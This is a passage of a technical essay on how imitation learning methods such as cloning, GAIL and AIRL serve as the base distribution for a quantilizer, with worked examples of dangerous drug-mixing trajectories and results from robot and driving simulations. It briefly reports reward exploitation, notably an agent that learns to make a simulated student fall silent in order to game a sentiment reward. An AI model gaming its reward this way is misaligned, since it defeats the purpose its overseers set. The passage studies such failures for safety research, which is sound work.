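Here E_dem[r] and E_π[r] are the expected total rewards of the demonstrator and of a policy π. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, and ψ is a penalty on rewards that merely fit accidents in the recordings. The chosen reward makes the demonstrator score as high as possible relative to the best competing policy. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that maximizes E_π[r] + H(π) under that reward.

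Ho and Ermon proved that these two stages together find the policy that minimizes a distance between its occupancy and the demonstrator's, minus the entropy term. The penalty ψ determines which distance is used. With no penalty, the two occupancies match exactly.

The proof treats the reward as the Lagrange multipliers in a search for the most random policy whose occupancy equals the demonstrator's. Each pair of state and action has a reward, which the policy collects on every visit. The reward rises if the policy visits the pair too rarely and falls if it visits too often. Once the rewards settle, the policy that earns the most, counting its entropy, has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy. Inverse reinforcement learning finds these same settled rewards, so even someone who cares only about inferring a reward is implicitly matching occupancy.

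Matching the recordings exactly isn't useful in a large environment, because a finite sample omits most of the state-action pairs that the demonstrator might visit, and a policy that matched the sample exactly could never visit them. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that produces a smoother measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when two distributions are identical and reflects how well the best possible classifier could tell them apart. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still describes GAIL as minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with an entropy bonus.

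The classifier is the discriminator. Let D(s, a) be its probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, but many later papers use this convention.) The GAIL objective is

min over π, max over D:  E_dem[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where λ sets the weight on entropy. The discriminator tries to make the first two terms large by giving high probabilities to the demonstrator's pairs and low ones to the policy's. The policy affects the second term, and making it small is the same as earning a reward of −log(1 − D(s, a)) at each step. One round of training has three stages:

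1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions. Ho and Ermon recorded 50,000 steps per round for most of their simulated robots.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it separates these pairs better from the demonstrator's.
3. Compute the reward for each recorded step. Then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of actions that led to high total reward afterwards, with a limit on how far the policy can change in one round.

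The search begins in stage 3. The discriminator scores how closely the policy's behavior over the rest of the run resembles the demonstrator's, whereas cloning scores each action against the one the demonstrator took. Training can therefore favor an action that no person takes, if high rewards at later steps outweigh the low reward at that step.

This process uses a lot of search relative to the amount of data. For the robot HalfCheetah, GAIL ran for 500 rounds, or 25 million steps, to imitate datasets of 200 to 1,250 recorded state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon say this was comparable to the trial and error needed to train the demonstrator, which was also a machine, on the true reward.

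### Why an exact match leaves nothing to exploit

The best possible discriminator gives each pair the value

D(s, a) = ρ_dem(s, a) / ( ρ_dem(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) )

where ρ_dem and ρ_π are the occupancies of the demonstrator and the policy. If the demonstrator visits a pair three times as often as the policy, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the policy visits it three times as often, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. At an exact match D is 0.5 everywhere, so every step earns 0.69 and no change in behavior earns more per step.

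Until the imitator matches people, its reward can be exploited. In the bollard example, suppose the imitator passes on the left 70% of the time and people do so 80% of the time. The best discriminator then gives a reward of 0.76 for passing on the left and 0.51 for passing on the right. If the discriminator were frozen here and the policy fully optimized against it, the imitator would always pass on the left, which is further from people's 80% than the original 70%. GAIL instead changes the policy a little and then updates the discriminator. If the policy overshoots to 90%, the reward becomes 0.64 for the left and 1.10 for the right, which pushes the policy back toward 80%. A developer should therefore not use a discriminator from the middle of training as a fixed reward. One from the end of a perfect run would be useless because it would reward everything equally.

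The argument also assumes that all runs have the same length. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so if a run can end early, a policy gets more reward by prolonging it, even when it already matches the demonstrator at every step. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that on tasks where better behavior leads to longer runs, this reward did much better than the alternatives, apparently because it encourages long runs whether or not they resemble the demonstrations. The advantage disappeared when they used a technique that treats the end of a run as a state with its own learned reward. Mostly negative rewards have the opposite bias and encourage an agent to end the run quickly.

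Training usually stops before an exact match. The proof that GAIL reaches a match assumes that the discriminator is the best possible one in every round, but in practice it gets only a few updates per round. The policy network may be unable to represent the demonstrator's behavior, and reinforcement learning can miss improvements because it finds them only by trying them. Because the recordings are a finite sample, the discriminator can also learn to recognize them by irrelevant details, which produces a reward that has little to do with how people behave. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, gives the example of a discriminator that works from images and memorizes the exact color of a patch of pixels in one recording.

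For a quantilizer, the most worrying imitation error is a small amount of behavior that people never show. If a policy spends a fraction p of its steps on things the demonstrator never does, and otherwise behaves like the demonstrator, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in Ho and Ermon's scaling is about 0.69p. With p = 0.001 that is 0.0007, out of a maximum of 1.39, so removing the last of this behavior barely improves the objective. Cloning is no stricter, since a cloned policy that gives probability 0.001 to an action nobody takes has a log loss in that state only about 0.001 higher than a perfect copy's. If the unhuman steps all fall in one run out of a thousand, a quantilizer that ranks whole runs with q = 0.01 could choose such a run one time in ten.

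### Scores on simulated robots

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid run. The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. The scores below are average total rewards on three of the tasks. HalfCheetah is a running robot, and Reacher is an arm that has to move its tip to a target.

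| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL did far better than cloning on most of the robots, especially with few demonstrations. The exception was Reacher, where GAIL with four demonstrations did worse than random actions, which scored −43.2. Ho and Ermon also tested two methods that match hand-chosen features. These did well on some robots but were consistently worse than random actions on the four-legged Ant. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to features that cannot express what the demonstrator is doing.

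*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern. To find a better way to turn the discriminator's output into a reward, they had a language model write candidate formulas, trained policies with 200 of them on a simple video game, and kept the formulas whose policies came closest to the demonstrator's states and actions. They call the method that uses the best formula DAIL. In their experiments, a policy that visited state-action pairs about seven times as often as the demonstrator was usually behaving almost at random. GAIL still gives such a pair 18% of the reward it would get if the policy and the demonstrator visited it equally often, compared with less than 1% under DAIL.

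They compared DAIL with cloning on four simulated robots, using ten demonstrations and keeping only every twentieth step.

| Task | Cloning | DAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 1.72 |
| Walker2d | 0.04 | 0.97 |

On this scale, 0 is the average score of a policy that acts at random, and 1 is the average score of the demonstrator, which is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, not a person. A perfect copy would score 1 on average. DAIL scored 1.72 on Hopper, the one-legged robot, so its margin over random behavior was 72% larger than the demonstrator's. DAIL also scored 1.65 in a separate comparison, and several other adversarial methods scored about 1.5, so the result isn't a fluke of one run.

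A policy that scores 1.72 has therefore not matched its demonstrator's occupancy. One possible cause is harmless. Chirra and colleagues used successful runs as demonstrations, and if the demonstrator sometimes fails, a faithful copy of its successes will beat its average. Alternatively, the search may have found a way of hopping that the demonstrator never used. We can't tell from the score which happened, but the difference matters for a quantilizer. In the second case, the base distribution contains behavior that nobody demonstrated, and the harm it does may be unrelated to the harm the demonstrator does.

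A score of exactly 1 would not show a match either, because very different ways of moving can earn the same total. The results give almost no evidence about human-likeness, because task scores measure competence and the demonstrators in these experiments were machines. The setup also handicaps cloning, because the experimenters discarded 95% of the steps to make the tasks harder, which left about 500 state-action pairs in DAIL's ten demonstrations. Someone recording people would normally keep every step.

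### Human and machine-made demonstrations

Orsini and colleagues checked whether results with machine demonstrators also hold for human demonstrators. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and data, varying more than 50 design choices. Two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, had demonstrations from both a human operator and a trained agent.

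Compared with the agent's demonstrations, the human's required smaller discriminators, slower discriminator training and stronger regularization, meaning measures that keep a network from memorizing its data. With human demonstrations, it also worked better to show the discriminator only the states and not the actions. Orsini and colleagues concluded that machine-made demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, though they caution against drawing general conclusions from two tasks.

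They suggest several reasons why human data is harder to match. People pause to think, so in the same state they may do nothing many times before they act. Their choices may also depend on more than the current state. In these recordings, people decided when the task was done, while the agent always had to continue for 200 steps and some human demonstrations ran longer, so an exact match may have been impossible.

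The best reward also depended on the source of the demonstrations. The reward log D − log(1 − D), which comes from a variant named adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), was best with machine demonstrations, but GAIL's −log(1 − D) did better with human ones. In theory, the AIRL reward minimizes a divergence that becomes infinite if the policy does anything that the demonstrator never does. GAIL's reward instead minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit and penalizes the policy equally for adding behavior and for leaving some out. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the limit helps when the policy cannot match the demonstrator exactly.

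In theory, the AIRL reward is much stricter about behavior that people never show, which is what a quantilizer's base distribution most needs to exclude. But on the two tasks with human data, the more lenient reward produced policies that earned more task reward. Neither comparison measured how often the policies did something that no person had done.

### Adding an adversarial reward to cloning

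*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* tested the combination of cloning and adversarial imitation on human behavior. The researchers built a virtual playroom with toys and furniture, where pairs of people played short games. One person, the setter, typed an instruction or a question, such as a request to lift an object, and the other, the solver, carried it out or answered. The researchers collected 610,608 episodes, about two years of interaction.

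Their agents learned to play both roles. For the solver, the researchers added a GAIL reward to the cloning objective. The discriminator's input was short sequences of images and text, without the agent's actions. Cloning therefore trained the agent to act as people do in a given situation, and the GAIL reward trained it to reach the situations that people reach. Human raters watched recordings of the solvers and judged whether they had succeeded.

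| Training | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 20% |
| Cloning with auxiliary objectives | 37% |
| The same, with the GAIL reward | 47% |
| The same, with replayed human setters | 57% |
| Humans | over 90% |

The auxiliary objectives trained the network to connect images with words, for example by predicting whether an instruction and a scene came from the same episode. They added 17 points, compared with 10 for the GAIL reward. In the last agent, half of the solver's practice episodes used instructions replayed from human recordings instead of instructions from another copy of the agent, which were often impossible to follow early in training. This change added another 10 points.

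On a simpler task, putting a named object on a bed, GAIL didn't work without cloning. An agent trained with GAIL and auxiliary objectives alone never improved on its random starting point, despite 40,498 successful human episodes. The researchers concluded that GAIL is better at reshaping behavior already learned by cloning than at learning it from scratch. Orsini and colleagues found that starting from a cloned policy helped little if the rest of training used only adversarial imitation, because the untrained discriminator quickly made the policy worse. In the playroom, the cloning objective stayed on throughout training, which probably kept the policy close to human behavior while the discriminator was still poor.

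In the playroom, the two measures of human-likeness ranked the agents in opposite orders. The agents trained with GAIL succeeded more often than the cloned agents but were worse at predicting what people did next in held-out recordings. Only the success rate tests an agent in situations it reached itself, so an agent that drifts less can succeed more often while predicting worse. A quantilizer's base distribution has to do well on both tests, but neither measures whether it gives whole trajectories the right probabilities.

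DeepMind's later work on these agents relied less on adversarial imitation. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes a training method centered on cloning, which the researchers chose because they had plenty of human data. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) then added a reward learned from human judgments. People watched recordings of a cloned agent and marked where it made progress or had setbacks, and a model learned to predict those marks. Reinforcement learning on the model's predictions, combined with cloning, brought the agent to 92% of human performance. That reward measures success at the task, not resemblance to people. Training on it is a sensible way to build a capable agent, but it builds into the base distribution the optimization that a quantilizer is supposed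 to add later, in an amount limited by q.

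## Two numerical examples of a learned base distribution going wrong

Neither a task score nor a low training loss shows whether a learned base gives whole trajectories the right probabilities. In the first hypothetical example below, a policy matches human occupancy exactly but still does something dangerous that no person does. In the second, the quantilizer chooses only trajectories that come from a tiny error in the base.

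### Two doses of a painkiller

A patient takes two doses of a painkiller a few hours apart. Half of the time the patient takes drug A twice, and half of the time drug B twice. Either drug is safe alone, but taking one dose of each is dangerous, and no patient ever does this. The recordings contain only one state, "a dose is due", and don't show what the patient took earlier.

Consider a memoryless policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. If it picks each drug with probability 0.5 every time, its occupancy is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, exactly as for people. Recording whether the dose is the first or the second would make no difference, because people take A half of the time at both. The trajectories, however, are different:

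| Trajectory | People | Memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| B, then B | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.25 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.25 |

The policy mixes the drugs in half of its runs. Any reward that adds up over single doses has the same expected total for the policy and the patients, so the imitation gap is zero. The danger of mixing depends on both doses together, so a reward of that kind can't represent it.

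Now suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 ranks these trajectories by pain relief, and mixing the drugs relieves pain best. "A, then B" and "B, then A" rank highest and have a total probability of 0.5, so the quantilizer keeps only those two, each with probability 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Every patient now gets the dangerous combination. The 1/q guarantee still holds, because the chance of mixing has only doubled, but the learned base already mixed the drugs half the time. With the human distribution as its base, the quantilizer would never mix the drugs at any q.

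### Why both methods arrive at the mixing policy

GAIL's discriminator takes one state-action pair at a time. Here the two occupancies already match, so it rewards both drugs equally and nothing pushes the policy away from mixing. Ho and Ermon rely on the fact that only one memoryless policy has any given occupancy, so the memoryless policy that matches these patients' occupancy must be the one that mixes.

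Memoryless cloning learns the same policy. If p is the probability it gives to drug A, its expected loss per dose is −0.5 log p − 0.5 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. More recordings only make the estimate of p more precise.

The problem is general. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that under mild conditions every policy that uses its history has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy. In each state, the counterpart takes each action as often as the original does on average. One of their examples is a policy that repeats an action a fixed number of times and then stops. If it always stops at the tenth step, its counterpart stops with probability 0.1 at every step. Runs still average ten steps, but if each step were a day on antibiotics, one patient in ten would stop on the first day and about one in eight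 would continue for more than twenty days.

Laroche and colleagues also proved that the counterpart gives some probability to every trajectory that the original can produce. Forgetting the past can therefore make a behavior rarer but never removes it, and the trajectories it adds are the ones that no person would produce.

Human demonstrators nearly always use their history. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), even people who try to react only to the current situation draw on earlier actions, preferences and other information that the recordings leave out. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes an example similar to the drug one, in which a demonstrator picks left or right at random and keeps going that way until reaching the end. A memoryless clone moves back and forth and sometimes runs out of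 time, even with unlimited training data.

### Memory and whole trajectories

A cloned policy that can see the first dose learns to pick A or B with equal probability and then repeat that choice, which reproduces the human distribution. Its log loss is lower than the memoryless policy's, at 0.69 per run instead of 1.39 (log 2 for each dose), because it is uncertain only about the first dose. Action chunking also works here if the policy chooses both doses at once.

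Occupancy matching needs two changes. First, the discriminator must see both doses. The best discriminator then gives "A, then A" a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3 and "A, then B" a value of 0, so the rewards for the whole run are 1.10 and 0. Second, the policy needs memory, because without it, its second choice can't depend on its first. A memoryless policy that picks each drug half the time has exactly the same Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's trajectories as one that always gives drug A.

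Giving the policy memory isn't enough either if the discriminator still receives only single doses. The human policy and the mixing policy then match occupancy equally well, and GAIL's optional entropy bonus favors the mixing policy because that policy makes two random choices per run instead of one.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, agree that an imitator should match the distribution of trajectories. They compare occupancies instead because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, and so does the number of samples needed to estimate their distribution. They prove that the divergence between two occupancies is never larger than the divergence between the trajectory distributions. In the drug example, the occupancy divergence is zero even though the trajectory divergence is not.

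Cloning with memory can also require too many demonstrations. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that, for some demonstrators who use their history, the number of demonstrations needed to match the trajectory distribution grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the imitator knows exactly how the environment works. In the hard cases, the demonstrator's last action can depend arbitrarily on everything that came before. With 11 states and 10 steps, just under a billion demonstrations can be too few. Cloning with memory works in practice only to the extent that people's dependence on the past follows simpler patterns, such as repeating the first dose.

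### One percent of inhuman trajectories

In the second example, the policy has all the memory it needs, but its base distribution puts probability m = 0.01 on trajectories that no person produces. It gives every human trajectory 0.99 times its true probability.

Cloning minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people to the base, KL(P‖B), which is the average of log(P/B) over trajectories drawn from P. Here each human trajectory contributes log(1/0.99), so the divergence is 0.010. Over 100 steps, that is 0.0001 per action, which is easy to miss among the ordinary unpredictability of human choices.

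The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. On human trajectories, the average is 0.995 times the human probability. On inhuman ones, it is half the base's probability. The divergence is therefore

½ · [ log(1/0.995) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 · log 2 ] ≈ 0.0035

This is half the value under Ho and Ermon's scaling. GAIL compares occupancies, so its divergence can be lower still if the inhuman trajectories contain some ordinary steps.

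Let U be the set of inhuman trajectories. No trajectory's probability under the quantilizer, Q(τ), can exceed B(τ)/q. Adding up over U gives

Q(U) ≤ B(U)/q = m/q

The chance that the quantilizer picks an inhuman trajectory is at most min(1, m/q), and it reaches this limit if every inhuman trajectory scores higher than every human one. With m = 0.01, the limit is 2% at q = 0.5, 10% at q = 0.1, and 100% at q = 0.01, where the top 1% of the base can consist entirely of inhuman trajectories. An agent that instead draws 100 trajectories and takes the best would pick an inhuman one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The drug example is the case m = 0.5 and q = 0.5.

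This worst case requires the strange trajectories to score well. That is likely when the score omits something important, because a trajectory can then score highly for reasons that never apply to people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* reports an example in which an agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the KL divergence from the agent to the base policy, a language model trained to predict text, to 20 nats (units of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for the whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward.

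With a limit of 10 nats, the agent still used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 would also stay within 10 nats, because it makes no option more than 22,000 times as likely as under the base. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher repeatedly answering with silence. If they are right, the base made such silence more likely than people do, and the agent exploited that difference.

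The paper also gives a short proof that an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to people. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it with a tiny probability. The KL divergence from people to the imitator is then tiny. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the KL divergence from the agent to people is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that people never take.

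### Dropping half of human behavior

Now suppose the learned base makes the opposite mistake. It contains no inhuman trajectories, but it omits half of human behavior by probability and makes each remaining trajectory twice as likely as it is among people. Then B(τ) ≤ 2 · P(τ), where P is the human distribution, so Q(τ) ≤ 2 · P(τ)/q, which is twice the limit for a perfect base. If people cause some accident once in 100,000 runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 1,000 runs with a perfect base and at most twice in 1,000 runs with this one. Raising q to 0.02 restores the original limit. A base that omits 90% of human behavior makes the limit ten times as high.

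Missing behavior makes the agent less useful, because the lost half may contain the best plans. Learned policies do lose variety in practice, for example in simulated driving. But this loss is usually much less dangerous than a small amount of inhuman behavior.

One formula covers both mistakes. Suppose a group of trajectories has total probability m in the base, and every other trajectory is at most K times as likely in the base as among people. Then an event with probability h among people has probability at most (K · h + m)/q under the quantilizer. The base that is missing half of the human probability has K = 2 and m = 0. The base with 1% inhuman trajectories has K below 1 and m = 0.01. K multiplies a rate of harm that is already low among people, whereas the trajectories counted in m can all be harmful and can add as much as m/q to the probability of harm.

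### Which loss penalizes which mistake

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show that AIRL minimizes the KL divergence from the imitator to people, the reverse of cloning's. Applied to whole trajectories, the divergences behind cloning, GAIL and AIRL give the two mistakes very different penalties:

| | 1% inhuman | Half missing |
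|---|---|---|
| KL from people to base (cloning) | 0.010 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | 0.0035 | 0.22 |
| KL from base to people (AIRL) | infinite | 0.69 |
| Highest chance of an inhuman trajectory at q = 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 62 times larger for the mistake that matters less to a quantilizer. Even a base with 49% inhuman trajectories has a lower divergence than one that only drops half of human behavior. Cloning penalizes omissions even more heavily, since its loss is infinite for any base that completely omits a human trajectory.

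Ke and colleagues tested the same contrast in a problem with three actions, where the demonstrator takes two equally often and never takes the third. They computed the divergences exactly for three candidate policies. The best candidate sometimes takes the third action when measured by either the divergence that cloning minimizes or the one that GAIL minimizes, while the candidate with the lowest KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator always takes one of the demonstrator's two actions.

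AIRL's divergence therefore has the right direction for a quantilizer, but AIRL applies it to occupancies. In the drug example, that divergence is zero for the policy that mixes the drugs and 0.69 for always giving drug A, which never harms anyone. The divergence is also hard to estimate. Ke and colleagues note that no one can tell from a finite set of recordings which behavior a demonstrator never shows, so an infinite penalty on such behavior can't be computed reliably.

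In Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, matching the demonstrator's states explained most of the advantage over cloning, and the direction of the divergence mattered less. However, the experiments measured only task reward.

Cloning has one compensating advantage if the policy has memory, because Foster and colleagues' trajectory-level guarantee for the log loss also limits m. With N demonstrations, they bound the squared Hellinger distance between the cloned and human trajectory distributions by 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/N, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Inhuman trajectories contribute their full probability to this distance, so m can't exceed the bound either. With 10¹⁰⁰ candidate policies and δ = 0.01, getting m below 0.0001 takes about 4.7 million demonstrations. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then pick an inhuman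 trajectory at most 1% of the time. The bound requires that one of the candidate policies match people exactly. No memoryless policy does so in the drug example, and m stays at 0.5 however many recordings there are.

### Using the action probabilities

Cloning and GAIL both produce a policy that gives an explicit probability for every action, so a developer can sample from either policy or edit it. For example, the developer could remove the least likely actions in each state, up to a total probability of 0.001, and rescale the rest. Over 100 steps, this makes the remaining trajectories at most 1/0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 1.11, times as likely. The edit removes some inhuman behavior and may also remove some human behavior, but missing human behavior harms a quantilizer less than inhuman behavior does. It wouldn't stop the policy from mixing the drugs, because each dose has a probability of 0.5 and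 only the combination is inhuman.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that deliberately makes the less harmful mistake of giving actions too little probability. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that the data support well enough, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives an action a probability of 0.001 and another gives it zero, the imitator never takes it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

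As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, the imitator never makes any action more likely than the demonstrator does, so its trajectories include nothing inhuman and m = 0. It asks for help less and less often as it learns. The exact method takes far too much computation to run. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests approximating it with a collection of separately trained models, but hesitates to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the collection might omit the correct model.

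## Simulated drivers, from highway recordings to the Waymo benchmark

Companies test self-driving cars in simulated traffic, and the tests are only useful if the other simulated drivers behave like people. Popular simulators either replay recorded cars, which don't react to anything new, or control the cars with simple rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), such rules reproduce average traffic but not the variety of individual drivers. Traffic researchers therefore try to learn a distribution of human driving from recordings, and a quantilizer needs the same kind of distribution as its base. The demonstrators here are mostly people, whereas most of the robot experiments above used machine demonstrators.

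### Ten seconds on a highway

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) used recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 near San Francisco. Each dataset records every car's position ten times a second for 45 minutes, on a stretch of road 500 to 640 meters long where traffic ranged from free-flowing to jammed.

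They trained four neural networks to drive, two by cloning and two by GAIL. One of each pair had a memory of earlier observations. Each network received 51 numbers describing the current moment, including the car's speed, its position in the lane, the distance and relative speed of nearby objects, and flags for having crashed, left the road or driven backwards. It output a probability distribution over acceleration and turning rate, and the simulator drew an action from it ten times a second.

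Each test run started from a recorded moment, and the policy drove one randomly chosen car for ten seconds while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. Kuefler and colleagues ran every policy 20 times on each of 1,000 such scenes. They also tested a driver that follows hand-written rules and a driver that ignores the road and draws all its actions from one fixed distribution.

Cloning without memory predicted a car's position best for about the first two seconds, but then its errors accumulated while GAIL's trajectories stayed more stable. The GAIL policies collided less often than the cloned ones and spent much less time off the road. Only the GAIL policies and the rule-based driver could stay on the road for long stretches. GAIL also came closest to the human rate of lane changes. Memory improved GAIL but mostly did not improve cloning, so the cloned cars probably failed because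 they drifted into unfamiliar states rather than because they lacked information about the past.

GAIL's driving still differed from people's. The version with memory rarely braked hard, and on straight road it alternated between small left and right turns. Its actions were about right on average but came in the wrong sequence. The discriminator scored one moment at a time, and the 51 numbers did not include the previous action, so it could hardly detect the alternation. The swerving cyclist in the canal example fails in the same way, but this policy was trained on real human data.

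Some tests of human-likeness reveal little. The driver with one fixed distribution matched people's overall distributions of speed, acceleration and turning rate very well, but it drove straight ahead whatever was in front of it and crashed often.

The collision rates are hard to interpret because the replayed cars' only reaction to the imitator was to brake when they were about to hit it from behind. If the imitator slowed down where the recorded driver had not, the car behind might still run into it. The rule-based driver, which should never collide, collided about as often as GAIL with memory, so the simulator may have caused many of GAIL's collisions. The braking would also hide some of the imitator's mistakes, such as cutting in too sharply.

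The way runs ended may also have helped GAIL. The simulator stopped a run as soon as the car crashed, left the road or drove backwards. Orsini and colleagues found in other tasks that GAIL's reward is biased toward long runs, and this bias would have discouraged all three.

### When every car is an imitator

A traffic simulator has to control every car. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took a GAIL policy that had learned to drive among replayed cars and gave it control of more and more cars at once. Its position errors rose quickly. The neighboring cars had always behaved like people in training, but now they were imitators too, and a small error by one car put the cars around it into states that were absent from the policy's training.

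Bhattacharyya and colleagues solved part of this problem by training a single policy to drive many cars at once. They started with a few cars, added ten every 200 rounds of training, and finished with 100. This policy's errors grew much more slowly as it controlled more cars.

They then added hand-written penalties to GAIL's reward. A car received the full penalty for colliding or for leaving the road by more than ten centimeters, and half of it for braking harder than 3 meters per second squared. In a smoother version, the off-road penalty started to rise half a meter from the edge of the road, and the braking penalty started to rise at 2 meters per second squared.

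GAIL has no built-in knowledge of traffic, so it has to learn from examples that collisions are worse than, say, an unusual following distance. The penalties supplied that knowledge directly. The smoother penalties also began before the event, which made it easier for reinforcement learning to identify the earlier action that caused it. The policies with penalties collided, braked hard and left the road much less often, and their cars stayed closer to the recorded paths over 20 seconds.

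Penalties of this kind are limited for a quantilizer because they push a behavior toward zero instead of toward the rate at which people do it, though pushing it toward zero is acceptable for collisions. They also can't cover harms the designer hasn't thought of.

### What the Waymo score measures

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, runs a public benchmark called the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Its dataset contains about 487,000 training scenes, each nine seconds long, recorded by sensors on Waymo's vehicles. A simulator receives one second of a scene and a map, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

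The benchmark's realism score uses ten features of each road user's behavior. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the 2025 weights. Colliding and leaving the road count for 0.25 each. Distance to the nearest object and time to collision count for 0.10 each. The other six, including speed, acceleration and running a red light, count for 0.05 each.

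Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the formula:

score = Σ over features d of w_d · [ Π P_{d,a}(k*) ]^(1/|V|)

For each feature d and road user a, the evaluator pools the values from all 32 runs and all time steps into a histogram with 20 bins. P_{d,a}(k*) is the share of the histogram in the bin where the recorded value fell at a given moment. The evaluator takes the geometric mean of these shares over V, the set of moments and road users it scores. The final score is the sum of these means across features, weighted by w_d. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because what people will do in the next eight seconds is uncertain and its 32 runs would differ.

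Because the histogram pools all time steps, the order of events doesn't affect the score. A car that accelerates and then slows down has the same speed histogram as one that does the reverse. The benchmark's designers accepted this so that simulated drivers would not have to match the recording at every moment. As a result, the score, like occupancy matching, can't detect inhuman sequences of ordinary steps.

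The formula also favors common behavior over rare behavior. Suppose one car is at a junction where 60% of people turn left and 40% turn right, and the score depends only on a feature that separates the two turns. A simulator that turns left in 60% of its runs scores 0.6 when the recorded driver turned left and 0.4 when the driver turned right. Over many such scenes, its average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A simulator that always turns left scores 1 in 60% of the scenes and 0 in the rest, so it gets a higher average, 0.60, despite never turning right.

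This bias shrinks when a scene has several scored cars, because one zero makes the geometric mean zero. With two such independent cars, the best simulator turns left 69% of the time, and with eight, 61%. For the same reason, a simulator scores best if its cars collide less often than people do.

### Four ways to improve a cloned driver

SMART, a 2024 model, treats driving much as a language model treats text. It divides movement into half-second pieces, matches each to the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary of typical moves, and predicts every road user's next move from the map and everyone's earlier moves. Its training minimizes log loss on recorded moves, so SMART is a cloned policy with memory. Several groups have started from SMART and tried to reduce its drift in different ways.

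CAT-K, short for "closest among top K", keeps training supervised but changes the states the model trains on. The model drives through a recorded scene. At each step it picks, from its K most likely moves, the one that brings the car closest to where the recorded car went. The model then learns to make the moves that stay near the recording from the states it has reached. This resembles DAgger, except that the recording provides the correction instead of a human driver. CAT-K needs no reward and no search over consequences, but because it steers every run toward the recording, the model never trains on the states it would reach if it drove freely.

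DecompGAIL (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the cloned model and adds an adversarial reward while keeping the cloning loss. SMART-R1 (Pei and colleagues) and RLFTSim (Ahmadi and colleagues) use the benchmark's realism score as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The table gives results on the benchmark's test scenes as of September 2025. The scores and distances come from Guo and colleagues, and the collision and off-road figures come from Pei and colleagues' comparison of SMART-R1 with SMART and CAT-K. A dash marks a model outside that comparison. The "closest run" column gives the average distance, in meters, between the recorded path and the nearest of the 32 simulated ones.

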